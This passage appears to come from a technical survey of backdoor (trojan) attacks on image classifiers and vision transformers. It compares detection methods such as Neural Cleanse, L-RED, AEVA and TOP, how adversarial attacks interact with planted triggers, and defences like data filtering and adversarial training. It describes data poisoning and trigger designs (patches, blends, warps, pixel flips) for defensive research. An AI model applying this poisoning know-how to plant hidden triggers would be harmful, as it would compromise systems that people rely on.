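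In the BadNets networks, the recovered patterns appeared in the same corner as the white square and looked roughly like it, though some pixels were missing and many had different colours. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour during training, and because the penalty on size removes redundant pixels.

In the two Trojan networks, the target class was unusually close, but the recovered patterns looked nothing like the triggers. They were in another part of the picture and were about eleven times smaller in one network and six times smaller in the other. Both patterns still activated the backdoor neurons far more than clean pictures did. On Trojan Square, the average response was 2.1 for clean pictures, 8.1 with the recovered pattern and 17.1 with the original. But the lists of most important neurons for the recovered and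 original patterns barely overlapped. Wang and colleagues think that a Trojan Attack also alters neurons it doesn't aim at, so that many patterns besides the trigger lead to the target class. The search would then find the smallest of these.

Attempts to repair the networks also test whether the recovered pattern and the original trigger use the same mechanism. Wang and colleagues used the recovered pattern to decide which neurons to switch off. On traffic signs, switching off 30 percent of the neurons in the second-to-last layer stopped both patterns almost completely and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 5 percentage points. On Trojan Square, the same procedure reduced the success of the recovered pattern to 10.1 percent, but the original trigger still worked on 87.3 percent of pictures. The two patterns must therefore depend on partly different neurons.

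In another repair, they stamped the recovered pattern on some training pictures, kept the correct labels and trained for one more round. The original trigger's success rate on traffic signs fell from 97.40 to 0.14 percent. Extra training on clean pictures alone left it at 95.69 percent, so the recovered pattern made the difference. On the Trojan Square network, the repair lowered the success rate to 3.70 percent, but extra training on clean pictures alone lowered it to 10.91 percent. This result is therefore much weaker evidence that the recovered pattern and the trigger are related.

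### The measured size is an upper bound

If the search finds a working pattern of size 14.7, the distance to the class is at most 14.7 for the pictures used in the search and the success rate the pattern achieved. A smaller pattern may still work, because the loss of a neural network has many local minima, and a gradient-based optimiser can settle in one even when another gives a smaller pattern.

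A researcher who knows the trigger can at least check the result for the target class. All six recovered patterns in the table are smaller than the original triggers, as they should be. The 16.12 in the earlier run is slightly more than the white square's 16, but this is not necessarily a failure, because the search required success on more than 99 percent of pictures and a square of that size had reached only 97.40 percent.

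There is no such check for the other classes. If the search ends at 64 for a class without a backdoor, a better search might have ended at 60 or at 20. Neural Cleanse therefore compares upper bounds, and in principle a target class at 16 and another class at 64 could have the same true distance. The ranking is still correct if the optimiser overestimates the distance to every class by about the same factor, which is plausible because every class gets the same algorithm, pictures and required success rate.

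But poisoning might also make the search easier, if the trigger has the wide working region that *Gradient Shaping* describes. The optimiser would then get closer to the true minimum for the target class than for the others, making the measured gap between them larger than the true one. This hardly matters to a defender who only wants to detect a backdoor, but it makes the size of the gap less certain than its direction when the gap is used to argue that the target class is geometrically closer.

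The outcome also depends on how the defender runs the searches. On the same backdoored YouTube Face network, the full series of searches wrongly flagged 23 classes, while the version that uses less computation wrongly flagged nine. The target class stood out in both.

### Searching from one class at a time

Neural Cleanse pools pictures from all classes, which suits a trigger that works on any picture. If a trigger works only on pictures of cats, a search that must move 99 percent of all pictures into the target class won't find an unusually small perturbation unless the same one happens to work on the other classes too. Wang and colleagues suggested searching each pair of source and target classes separately, and found a backdoor of this kind in a classifier of handwritten digits.

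Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Revealing Backdoors, Post-Training, in DNN Classifiers via Novel Inference on Optimized Perturbations*, developed the pairwise approach for triggers too faint to see. They replaced the mask with an additive perturbation v, which changes every picture by the same amount, and measured its size by the L2 norm. For a source class s and a target class t, they searched for the smallest v that makes the network label at least 80 percent of the pictures from s as t. A model with K classes requires K(K − 1) searches, which is 90 for CIFAR-10 and 1,806 for the traffic signs.

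The search starts with no perturbation and repeatedly takes a short step in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in t, averaged over the pictures. It stops as soon as the network labels enough of them as t. This path may not be the most direct, and Xiang, Miller and Kesidis concede in *Revealing Backdoors* that a smaller perturbation could exist. As with Neural Cleanse, the size of the perturbation the search finds is therefore an upper bound on the size of the smallest one.

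They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with groups of 25 networks, which is better than using one network for each task because training runs vary. In one comparison, the perturbation had an L2 norm of 0.101 along the backdoored route and 1.243 where there was no backdoor. This difference is large enough to allow for considerable error in the optimiser, since the search would have had to overestimate the distance without a backdoor by a factor of at least twelve for the two distances to be equal.

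In their follow-up, *L-RED*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) showed how much the measurement depends on the number of pictures. They trained 60 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and ten clean ones. Half of the backdoors used a global trigger that changed pixel values by at most 2 grey levels, and the other half used a small square that changed four pixels by 50 levels. The attacker poisoned pictures from one, three or all nine possible source classes, with ten networks for each combination of trigger and number of source classes. The defender had eight clean pictures per class and required a success rate of 90 percent. A detection counted only if the defender also identified the right target class.

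| Search method | Global trigger: 1, 3 and 9 source classes | Small square: 1, 3 and 9 source classes | Clean networks correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair of classes separately | 5, 9 and 7 of 10 | 2, 3 and 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All source classes with equal weight | 2, 8 and 10 of 10 | 2, 5 and 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All source classes with adjustable weights | 10, 10 and 10 of 10 | 10, 10 and 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

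The pairwise method found only 29 of the 60 backdoors and raised three false alarms on the ten clean networks. With eight pictures and a required rate of 90 percent, the perturbation has to move all eight into the target class, since seven would be only 87.5 percent. A fairly small perturbation can often do this even without a backdoor, because it only has to work on those eight pictures. The distances for ordinary pairs are then too small, and the backdoored pair no longer stands out. A poor optimiser causes the opposite error, making distances too large. The size of the perturbation found is an upper bound on the smallest that works for the pictures in the search, but it may be smaller than the size needed for the class as a whole.

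Pooling the classes gives 72 pictures instead of 8, which explains why equal weighting worked so well when all nine classes were sources. With a single source class, equal weighting found only 2 of 10 backdoors for each trigger, because most of the pictures came from classes that the attacker had not used.

Xiang and colleagues combined the advantages of both methods by adjusting the weight of each source class during the search. The weights start equal and gradually shift toward the classes whose pictures move to the target most readily. The weight of class s is proportional to exp(q/T), where q is the share of its pictures that have already moved and T is the negative logarithm of the weighted share over all classes. Suppose that 90 percent of one class and 10 percent of another have moved. When the overall share is 0.1, T is about 2.3 and the first class gets 1.4 times the weight of the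 second. When the overall share is 0.8, T is about 0.22 and the ratio is 36. The gradual shift prevents a chance lead in the first few steps from committing the search to one class.

With two clean pictures per class instead of eight, this version still found 56 of the 60 backdoors and raised one false alarm on the ten clean networks. The attackers' shortcuts were evidently present in all the networks that the other two methods had missed. So a search that finds no unusually close class may only mean that the defender grouped the pictures badly.

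L-RED's statistical test also accounts for the number of classes, unlike Neural Cleanse's fixed threshold. It takes the reciprocal of each size, so that the closest class has the largest value, and fits a gamma distribution G to the values of all the other classes. The p-value is 1 − G(r)^K, where r is the largest value and K is the number of classes. If only one value in a thousand would normally exceed r, the p-value is about 0.01 for a model with ten classes, but 0.72 for a face-recognition model with 1,283.

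### Collateral damage

A backdoor can also bring the target class closer to classes from which the attacker took no pictures. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis call this collateral damage in *Revealing Backdoors*. For example, if an attacker poisons only pictures of cats, the trigger may also send many pictures of dogs and ships to the target class.

The linear example in which the attacker stamped only pictures of class s shows why this is likely. Training gave the target t a weight of +5 and s a weight of −5 on the trigger coordinate. Suppose an input of the uninvolved class u scores 4 higher for u than for t. Poisoning increases the length of the weights of t minus those of u from √8 to √(8 + 25), so the input's distance to t falls from 1.41 to 0.70. This happens because the trigger now raises the score of t on an input of any class. The weight of −5 changes only the score of s, so it does not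 affect the distance from u to t.

The detection rates in *L-RED* suggest the same for deep networks. With equal weights and a global trigger from three source classes, the search found 8 of 10 backdoors. The perturbation had to move 90 percent of the pictures from nine classes into the target class. Even if it moved every picture from the three source classes, it also had to move at least 85 percent of those from the six unpoisoned classes. The perturbation was still small enough to stand out, so the target class must have been unusually close to most of the unpoisoned classes as well. With one source class, the same method found only 2 of 10 backdoors, so the effect is not always this strong.

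Collateral damage makes the target class more of a general attractor than the attacker intended, which helps a defender who searches from all classes at once but complicates the pairwise search. Several classes may be a short distance from the target class, including some the attacker did not use as sources. A defender who treats the distances from those unused classes as normal will underestimate the normal distance. The shortest distance then stands out less, and the attacker's source classes are harder to identify.

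### Searching without access to the weights

All these searches need gradients, which a defender cannot compute directly if the model runs on someone else's server and returns only labels. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) estimated gradients by sending the model many slightly altered pictures and observing the labels. It then searched for an additive perturbation towards each class, with a penalty on the perturbation's L1 norm.

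Guo and colleagues measure the shape of the perturbation rather than its size. They divide it by its L1 norm, so that the absolute values add up to one, and record the largest one as the "adversarial peak". A perturbation spread evenly over 16 pixels has a peak of 0.0625, while one spread evenly over all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture has a peak of about 0.001. If the backdoor's trigger is a small patch, a search towards the target class should change mostly a few pixels and produce a high peak. They proved that in a linear model, nearly all of the perturbation falls on the trigger's pixels as the number of poisoned examples grows without limit.

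Deep networks were less consistent. In a CIFAR-10 test with a 4-by-4-pixel trigger, 47 percent of the target class's peaks fell within the range for the other classes. Guo and colleagues therefore took the highest peak across several pictures. If the pictures were independent, the chance that all six peaks from six pictures fell within that range would be 0.47⁶, or about 1 percent.

They applied the anomaly index to these maximum peaks, with a threshold of 4 they had chosen on a separate set of backdoored and clean networks. For each of three image datasets, they tested 240 backdoored and 240 clean networks. A backdoored network counted as correctly identified only if the method flagged the target class and no other.

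| Image collection | Backdoored networks correctly identified | Clean networks correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 96.7% | 99.2% |

These are the largest samples among the experiments described here, and they show that the effect is strong enough to detect even with rough estimates of the gradient. But they support a narrower claim than the sizes from Neural Cleanse do. Dividing by the norm removes the perturbation's size, so a high peak shows that the perturbation into the target class is concentrated in a few pixels, not that it is small. The method also works better with compact triggers. On TinyImageNet, it correctly identified at least 71.7 percent of the backdoored networks when the trigger was smaller than 14 by 14 pixels, but failed with larger triggers, whose perturbations spread over too many pixels to form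 a peak.

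## Where ordinary adversarial attacks land

Searches for the smallest perturbation aim at one class at a time, whereas an untargeted attack can end in any wrong class. Running an untargeted attack on a backdoored model therefore tests the claim that attacks end in the backdoor's target class more often than in other classes.

### Four in ten on CIFAR-10

Mu and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the training data of a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, and ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 random pictures from CIFAR-10. With the warp trigger WaNet, they found that the network gave the target label to more than 40 percent of the adversarial examples. In a clean network, the wrong labels came up about equally often. The result held whichever of the ten classes they chose as the target, so a general tendency for attacks to land in one particular class can't explain it.

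If the examples were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each label would receive 11 percent. The true contrast may be slightly larger than 40 percent against 11 percent, because an untargeted attack cannot move a picture of the target class into that class. If a tenth of the 10,000 pictures already belonged to the target class, 40 percent of all the pictures would equal 44 percent of those outside it.

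The even spread in the clean network could occur even if some classes were much closer to a given picture than others. If attacks turned all cats into dogs, all dogs into cats, and so on through five pairs of similar classes, each label would still receive a tenth of the examples. For the target class to receive 40 percent in the backdoored network, attacks probably had to move many pictures into it instead of into the classes they resembled.

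In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu and colleagues found the same tendency when the trigger was a blended image or a faint pattern of stripes, and when the model classified traffic signs. It held under both L2 and L-infinity limits on the perturbation, and with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. It also appeared with all-to-all backdoors, where the attacks mostly moved images of each class to the next class in the list, as the trigger does. Such a model has no single target class, so the attacks must have followed the paths between classes that poisoning created.

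Most of these extra results are coloured grids that show which label was most common, without the shares. Mu and colleagues also adjusted the perturbation settings separately for each backdoor and don't give the values. If they chose the settings based on the results, 40 percent is a favourable figure.

### Larger label sets and vision transformers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* reports much more mixed results. Karayalçin and colleagues used ready-made backdoored vision transformers from BackdoorBench, a public collection. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and exchanges information among all of them, while a convolutional network builds up its answer from small neighbourhoods. The attack was PGD with five steps and a limit of 8 grey levels.

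The table gives the share of 3,200 adversarial examples that ended in the target class, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix. Each cell covers three models, trained with 1, 5 and 10 percent of the data poisoned. Two triggers are new here. SSBA adds a faint pattern that a network computes for each picture, and BPP reduces the number of colour levels.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 (even spread: 11%) | CIFAR-100 (even spread: 1%) | Tiny-ImageNet (even spread: 0.5%) |
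|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 14, 15, 20% | 0.6, 5.5, 7.6% | not tested |
| Trojan Attack patch | 18, 20, 18% | 0.6, 0.8, 0.7% | 4.2, 2.9, 3.1% |
| Blended image | 21, 18, 19% | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2% | not tested |
| WaNet | 11, 35, 38% | 1.9, 1.9, 4.0% | 4.7, 8.0, 4.6% |
| Input-aware pattern | not tested | 0.5, 0.3, 0.0% | not tested |
| SSBA | 17, 17, 16% | 0.2, 0.0, 0.1% | 3.9, 3.8, 69.5% |
| BPP | 32, 59, 21% | 28.9, 31.2, 41.5% | not tested |

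In every CIFAR-10 model, the target label's share of attacks is at or above an even spread, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all the models have the same target label and the comparison includes no clean transformer. For the blended image, SSBA and the Trojan patch, the share stays between 16 and 21 percent however much of the data is poisoned, so the label may attract that many attacks in any transformer trained on these pictures. WaNet is more convincing because its share rises from 11 to 38 percent as poisoning increases.

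On CIFAR-100, the blended trigger's target class received only a fifth of its even share. WaNet's target class received 2 to 4 percent, which is above its even share, but other classes in the same models received similar percentages. The backdoor may still have had some effect, since the same label received less than 1 percent in most of the models with other triggers. The effect is clear in the BPP models, where the target class received about 30 to 40 times its even share, so a large effect is possible even with a hundred classes.

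A trigger's success rate poorly predicts how many adversarial attacks land in the target class. With 5 percent poisoning on CIFAR-100, the blended trigger succeeded on 99.5 percent of pictures and the BadNets patch on only 78.7 percent, yet over 20 times as many attacks landed in the patch's target class. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, doubling the poisoning rate from 5 to 10 percent raised the share of attacks landing in SSBA's target class from 3.8 to 69.5 percent, although the trigger worked on more than 90 percent of pictures in both models. Each setting had only one model, so the jump could come from the extra poisoning or from random variation in training.

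Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the effect reported by Niu and colleagues is largely confined to datasets with few classes, though their own BPP results are an exception. Mu and colleagues also report seeing the effect on Tiny-ImageNet with a convolutional network, but they give no share.

The change of architecture can't fully explain the difference either. With WaNet on CIFAR-10 at 10 percent poisoning, 38 percent of attacks on the transformer landed in the target class, compared with 40 percent for the convolutional network. The trigger's visibility helps explain some rows, since an attack limited to 8 levels can't produce a bright patch. But the blended image and SSBA triggers are also faint, and they did worse than the BadNets patch on CIFAR-100. The remaining possible explanation is the strength of the attack. The transformer experiments all used five steps, but the settings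 for the convolutional networks are unknown.

### How an attack can miss a closer class

The formula for the gradient shows how PGD can go past the closest class. A classifier gives each class k a score z and converts the scores into probabilities p that add up to 1. For a picture whose correct label is y, the gradient of the usual loss is

∇L = Σ p(k)·∇(z(k) − z(y)), summed over all wrong classes k.

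Each wrong class pulls the image in the direction that raises its score relative to the correct class's score. The strength of the pull is how steeply the relative score rises, multiplied by the probability the model already gives the wrong class.

Suppose that a model gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat", 0.09 for "dog" and 0.0001 for the target class. Suppose also that moving toward "dog" raises its score relative to "cat" by 1 per unit of distance, and that moving toward the target raises its score relative to "cat" by 10, because of the backdoor. The two directions are at right angles, and the other classes are ignored. A difference in scores is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so "dog" becomes as likely as "cat" at a distance of ln(0.9/0.09)/1, or about 2.3, and the target does so at ln(0.9/0.0001)/10, or about 0.91.

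The class "dog" is two and a half times as far away as the target, but its pull is 0.09 × 1, or 0.09, while the target's is 0.0001 × 10, or 0.001. The first step therefore points almost entirely towards "dog". That step raises the probability of "dog", which increases its pull, and the attack ends in that class.

An attack with an L-infinity limit keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, but the same weights determine most of those signs. This would explain why backdoors that a targeted search finds easily may have no detectable effect on untargeted attacks. It may also be one reason the effect weakens with more classes, since with a hundred labels a picture is more likely to resemble another class to which the model already gives some probability.

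### Whether the attacks use the backdoor

An adversarial example can reach the target class through the backdoor or through a mechanism that a clean network also has. Measurements inside the network can help distinguish the two and thereby test the conjecture by Mu and colleagues that attacks activate the same neurons as the trigger.

Niu and colleagues compared features, the numbers that a network passes to its final layer. They took the adversarial examples of the backdoored network and measured the L2 distance from their features to those of triggered pictures. They then measured the distance to the features of adversarial examples made on a clean network. These are the averages on CIFAR-10:

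| Trigger | Distance to triggered pictures | Distance to the clean network's adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.97 | 2.09 |
| Stripes | 0.93 | 1.86 |
| Blended image | 0.82 | 1.60 |
| Input-aware pattern | 0.75 | 1.64 |
| WaNet | 0.90 | 2.64 |

On traffic signs, the contrast ranged from small for the BadNets patch (0.87 against 1.18) to large for the blended image (0.22 against 1.10).

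Mu and colleagues measured how far the adversarial examples of backdoored and clean networks were from the triggered pictures. For WaNet, the distance was 15.85 for the backdoored network and 48.13 for the clean one. For the input-aware pattern, the distances were 28.66 and 40.42, respectively.

These distances are less informative than they seem. The final layer calculates the label directly from the features, so two pictures assigned to the same class will usually have similar features, even if the network put them there for different reasons. In a two-dimensional map of the features by Niu and colleagues, ordinary pictures of the target class lie close to the adversarial and triggered ones. A better test would compare adversarial examples that land in the target class with ordinary pictures of that class, or use features from an earlier layer.

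Karayalçin and colleagues recorded a transformer's internal state for the same pictures with and without the trigger, then averaged the difference at each layer to get a "backdoor direction". Most of the backdoor's effect depends on this direction, since removing it from the weights of 33 models lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7 to 6.7 percent. Clean accuracy barely changed, falling from 82.8 to 82.0 percent.

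For each adversarial example, they calculated the cosine similarity between the change in the internal state and this direction. A value of 1 means the two point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles and −1 that they are opposite. In the CIFAR-100 models with 10 percent poisoning, the average similarity in a middle layer of the BPP model was 0.84 for examples that ended in the target class and 0.21 for those that ended elsewhere. For the WaNet model, the averages were 0.72 and −0.18. Few attacks on the WaNet model reached the target class, but most of those that did evidently activated the backdoor.

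With the BadNets patch, the average in the same layer was 0.08 for both groups. The groups differed clearly only near the output, with last-layer averages of 0.29 and −0.02. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of this late difference to the label itself, and the same objection applies to feature distances just before the final layer.

The share of attacks that land in the target class can be misleading on its own. In the WaNet model for CIFAR-10, 38 percent of attacks landed there, but their average similarity in the middle layer was only 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Some of these attacks used the backdoor direction and many did not. In the CIFAR-100 model, 4 percent of attacks landed in the target class, but most of those did so through the backdoor. A defender who only counts labels would see a stronger effect in the CIFAR-10 model.

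### Whether poisoned models are easier to attack

A backdoor adds a route out of each class, so poisoned models might be easier to fool with adversarial attacks. This is hard to see with full-strength PGD, which fools ordinary networks on almost every input, with or without a backdoor. *Attack To Defend* (Fares and Nandakumar, 2024) used a weaker test that could reveal a difference.

They trained a reference model on 2 percent of the clean training pictures and computed adversarial examples for it, using the smallest perturbation limit at which the examples fooled it almost every time. They then gave these examples to the suspect model and measured its sensitivity, which is the relative loss of accuracy. If accuracy falls from 94 to 33 percent, for example, the sensitivity is (94 − 33)/94, or 0.65. They called a model poisoned if its sensitivity exceeded a threshold, typically between 0.6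 and 0.7. The defender needs the suspect model's answers but not its weights.

On CIFAR-10, Fares and Nandakumar compared 50 clean networks with 20 or 50 poisoned ones for each of seven backdoor attacks. They detected 80 percent of the networks with blended triggers, 92.8 percent of those with patch triggers, and 90 to 100 percent for the other five attacks. On traffic signs, the rates were 90 to 100 percent.

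The difference in sensitivity seems real, but the reported rates are probably too good. On CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate is 6.8 percent in the patch and blend results and zero in the rest. Clean networks don't depend on the attack, so either the threshold or the set of clean networks must have changed between tests. For WaNet, the reported detection is perfect with no false alarms, which means every poisoned network was more sensitive than every clean one. The chance that a random poisoned network is more sensitive than a random clean one should then be 100 percent, but it is reported as 96.9. The attackers also poisoned between 5 and 50 percent of the training data, often far more than in the other experiments.

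The adversarial examples came from a clean reference model, so nothing steered them towards the trigger. If poisoned networks lose more accuracy on them, the networks may be more fragile in general, or they may respond to many patterns that only loosely resemble the trigger. Knowing which labels the examples received would help to decide between these explanations, but Fares and Nandakumar don't report them.

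They also tested the mechanism separately by attacking the poisoned networks directly. For each picture, they listed the 10,000 neurons whose activity changed most when they added the trigger and the 10,000 that changed most under an adversarial attack. The two lists overlapped more in poisoned networks than in clean ones. This comparison covers the whole network, which is an advantage over measuring features at the end. But some extra overlap would be expected anyway, because the trigger and the attack both change the label in a poisoned network, while only the attack does in a clean one.

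Fares and Nandakumar also argue that an attacker can't escape detection by hardening the poisoned model. When they trained a network to resist adversarial examples and respond to the trigger at the same time, the trigger's success rate fell substantially. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, obtained the opposite result for patches. They trained a network on poisoned CIFAR-10 data using adversarial training, which computes adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. The BadNets patch still worked on 100 percent of pictures. The poisoned network was also no easier to attack with PGD than a clean network trained the same way. Under PGD, it classified 46.28 percent of pictures correctly, compared with 45.32 percent for the clean network.

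Blended and warp triggers mostly failed after this training, with success rates of 3.37 and 3.61 percent. Fares and Nandakumar's argument may therefore hold for faint triggers, but a patch trigger can apparently still work in a robust model. Their method is also untested on vision transformers.

### Leaving the target class

Attacks can also perturb a triggered picture, which the model already assigns to the target class, to change its label. According to Karayalçin and colleagues, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that this takes substantially more PGD steps than changing the label of a clean picture, and that the triggered picture often returns to its original class.

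Karayalçin and colleagues confirmed on vision transformers that attacks often return pictures with a trigger to their original class, allowing 15 steps instead of five. On CIFAR-10 with 10 percent poisoning, between 60 and 71 percent of pictures with a BadNets, blended, WaNet or SSBA trigger returned to their original class, compared with the 11 percent expected if they were spread evenly across the other classes. On CIFAR-100, the share for most triggers was between about 18 and 33 percent, compared with an expected 1 percent. (The main text and the appendix give conflicting figures for the Trojan patch on CIFAR-100.) Attacks return these pictures to their original class much more consistently than they move clean pictures into the target class. This is understandable, because a picture of a cat with a trigger still shows a cat, and "cat" is the obvious label once the attack has weakened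 the trigger's effect.

Measurements inside the same CIFAR-10 models support this. The change the attack made in a middle layer had an average similarity to the backdoor direction of −0.81 for WaNet pictures that returned to their class and −0.85 for SSBA pictures, so the attack was largely reversing what the trigger had done. For the BadNets patch, the value was only −0.19 in that layer and reached −0.92 in the last layer, where any move away from the target class would make it more negative.

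One steep slope can make the target class both easy to enter and hard to leave. In the linear example from the section on theory, a clean picture had to move 0.39 to make up a deficit of 4 in score. A trigger that raises its coordinate by 1 adds 10 to the target's score and turns the deficit into a lead of 6, so the stamped picture must move 6/√104, or about 0.59, to get back to the boundary. Training rewards high confidence on stamped pictures, so it pushes them well past the boundary.

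Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, examined the surroundings of triggered pictures with random noise. They made at least 250 noisy copies of a picture, recorded the share p(k) of copies that received each label k, and calculated the entropy

W = −Σ p(k)·ln p(k).

If all the copies get the same label, W is 0, and the classifier is perfectly smooth around the picture at that level of noise. If 90 percent get one label and 10 percent another, W is about 0.33.

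On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, W was lower around triggered pictures than around clean ones, and the difference was greater for triggers that worked more reliably. Grosse and colleagues present this as a surprise. If a triggered picture sits close to its original class, as the idea of a shortcut suggests, noise should often push it back into that class.

The linear example resolves the conflict. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every coordinate typically changes the score gap between the target and original classes by 2.04. This moves about 2.5 percent of the noisy copies of a clean picture into the target class, but only 0.16 percent of the noisy copies of a triggered picture back to the original class. In this example, the classification is less stable around the clean picture, partly because noise occasionally activates the backdoor.

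The finding has two limitations. Grosse and colleagues stopped training their CIFAR-10 networks early, at about 60 percent accuracy on clean pictures and over 99 percent on triggered ones, so clean pictures would have had uncertain labels even without a backdoor. The team also found that other artificial patterns have the same smoothing effect, including some adversarial perturbations and the patterns produced by trigger inversion on clean networks. A smooth neighbourhood therefore suggests that some pattern dominates the picture, whether or not an attacker planted it.

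### Filtering training data by resistance to attack

Zhao and Wressnegger used the resistance of triggered pictures to build a defence for someone who controls training but doesn't trust the data. They first train an ordinary network on everything. They then attack each training picture with a method closely related to PGD, using five steps and a limit of 2 grey levels, and discard the pictures whose predicted labels don't change. Finally, they adversarially train a new network on the rest.

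Pictures with BadNets or Trojan patches withstood the attack, even when it ran for more iterations, but pictures with blended or warping triggers changed label about as readily as clean ones. The limit on how much the attack can change each pixel partly explains the difference. With a limit of 2 levels, the attack can weaken a patch that changes pixels by 200 levels by only 1 percent. A blend of one tenth changes no pixel by more than about 25 levels, so the same limit allows the attack to cancel 8 percent or more of it.

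Zhao and Wressnegger conclude that patches resist perturbations of up to 8 levels. Their result is for ResNet-18 and doesn't hold for the vision transformers, where PGD with this limit returned 68 percent of pictures with a BadNets patch to their original class.

The table follows six triggers through the defence on CIFAR-10. For each of them, 10 percent of the original data was poisoned.

| Trigger | Poisoned share of the pictures kept | Attack success: ordinary training on pictures kept | Attack success: adversarial training on all pictures | Attack success: adversarial training on pictures kept |
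|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.13% | 4.53% | 100% | 1.26% |
| Trojan patch | 0.06% | 1.56% | 100% | 1.44% |
| Input-aware pattern | 0.32% | 99.93% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Blended image | 10.04% | 99.95% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| SSBA | 10.49% | 100% | 7.57% | 4.94% |
| WaNet | 11.52% | 98.60% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

Filtering and adversarial training complement each other. Filtering removed all but about 54 of the 5,000 pictures with a BadNets patch, but it left roughly 4,500 of the 5,000 blended ones. Adversarial training neutralized the faint triggers that filtering missed. Stopping the input-aware pattern took both steps, since about 130 poisoned pictures among 41,000 were enough to restore the backdoor almost completely under ordinary training. Accuracy on clean pictures was lower after adversarial training, at about 83 percent, compared with 93 to 94 percent after ordinary training on the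 same filtered data.

Images without triggers can also resist a weak attack. When Zhao and Wressnegger applied the filter to unpoisoned traffic-sign data, it discarded about half of the images.

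## Perturbations that work on many images at once

A fixed trigger, unlike a typical PGD perturbation, moves nearly every image into the target class. This suggests testing whether a single perturbation changes more labels, or can be smaller, in a backdoored network than in a clean one. The comparison is needed because clean networks also have universal perturbations, so finding one is weak evidence of a backdoor on its own.

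### Building a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build a universal perturbation v from a set of images, starting with v = 0:

1. Take the next image x and check whether adding v changes its label. If it does, move on to the next image.
2. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra change r that moves x + v across a class boundary.
3. Add r to v. If v is now larger than the limit ξ, replace it with the nearest vector within the limit.
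4. Keep going through the set until v changes the labels of a chosen share of the images.

With a limit of 10 grey levels, perturbations built this way changed the labels of 78 to 94 percent of new photographs on six clean networks. The procedure doesn't search for the smallest such perturbation. When the researchers shuffled the images, they got a different perturbation each time, and no two of the five they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.1.

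A backdoor can shorten the perturbation that the procedure finds. Suppose three images each change label when a different coordinate rises by 3. The procedure arrives at (3, 3, 3), whose length is 5.2. With 300 such images, the length would be 52. Now suppose poisoning adds another coordinate, on which a rise of 2.5 sends every image to the target class. The procedure then moves along that coordinate first and stops at length 2.5, because the same change works on all the other images.

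If the backdoor needs a rise of 3.5, however, there is a shorter step along each image's own coordinate. The procedure again ends at 5.2, although 3.5 would have been enough. A targeted version, in which every step must lead to the same class, would find the shorter solution.

A fixed trigger is a universal perturbation by construction, since the attacker trains the network to return the target label whatever picture the trigger is on. The white square on the traffic signs covers 48 colour values, and adding 255 to each and capping the results at 255 produces the square on any picture. For a grey patch, the amount to add depends on the pixels underneath, so many searches use a mask instead. Warps and input-dependent patterns change each picture differently, so they are not universal perturbations in this sense. The attacker's design doesn't determine whether networks with those backdoors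 also have an unusually small universal perturbation.

### Moving a perturbation from one image to another

*TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) skips the building procedure and computes an ordinary untargeted PGD perturbation on each of n images. It then adds each perturbation to all n images, which gives n² combinations. The fool rate is the share of combinations in which the label changes. The fool concentration is the highest share of combinations that change to any single class.

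They illustrate the two measures with one perturbation applied to three images. The perturbation changes the labels of all three images, two of them to the same class, so the fool rate is 1 and the fool concentration is 2/3. The first row below shows a case like this, and the other two rows extend it to three perturbations.

| Perturbation computed on | Label of the shirt | Label of the boot | Label of the bag |
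|---|---|---|---|
| the shirt | coat | sneaker | coat |
| the boot | shirt | sneaker | bag |
| the bag | coat | coat | coat |

Seven of the nine labels are wrong, so the fool rate is 0.78. Five of the nine images are wrongly labeled "coat", so the fool concentration is 0.56. The defender doesn't need to know the target class to calculate either number. A perturbation that scatters images over many classes gives a high fool rate but a low concentration.

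Huster and Ekwedike first tried this on Fashion-MNIST, with a small convolutional network and a fully connected one. Two of their triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark, are easy for a linear rule to detect. They designed the other two so that no linear rule can separate triggered images from clean ones. The three-pixel flip mirrors the brightness of three pixels around their averages, so a value of 140 becomes 60 if the average is 100. The rank flip similarly exchanges one pixel's high and low values within each class, which keeps the pixel's overall distribution the same. A linear classifier trained with the three-pixel flip classified 67 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 84 percent without poisoning.

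| Trigger | Convolutional: fool rate | Convolutional: concentration | Fully connected: fool rate | Fully connected: concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Checkerboard | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Watermark | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Three-pixel flip | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Rank flip | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The results for the two flips are surprising because neither trigger is a fixed perturbation. No single added vector can turn 140 into 60 on one image and 60 into 140 on another. Yet perturbations from single images worked on most other images, and nearly always sent them to the same class. The networks may have learned to respond when a pixel doesn't match its surroundings. A large change to that pixel would then produce a mismatch on almost any image, and so act as a shared perturbation that the attacker didn't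 design.

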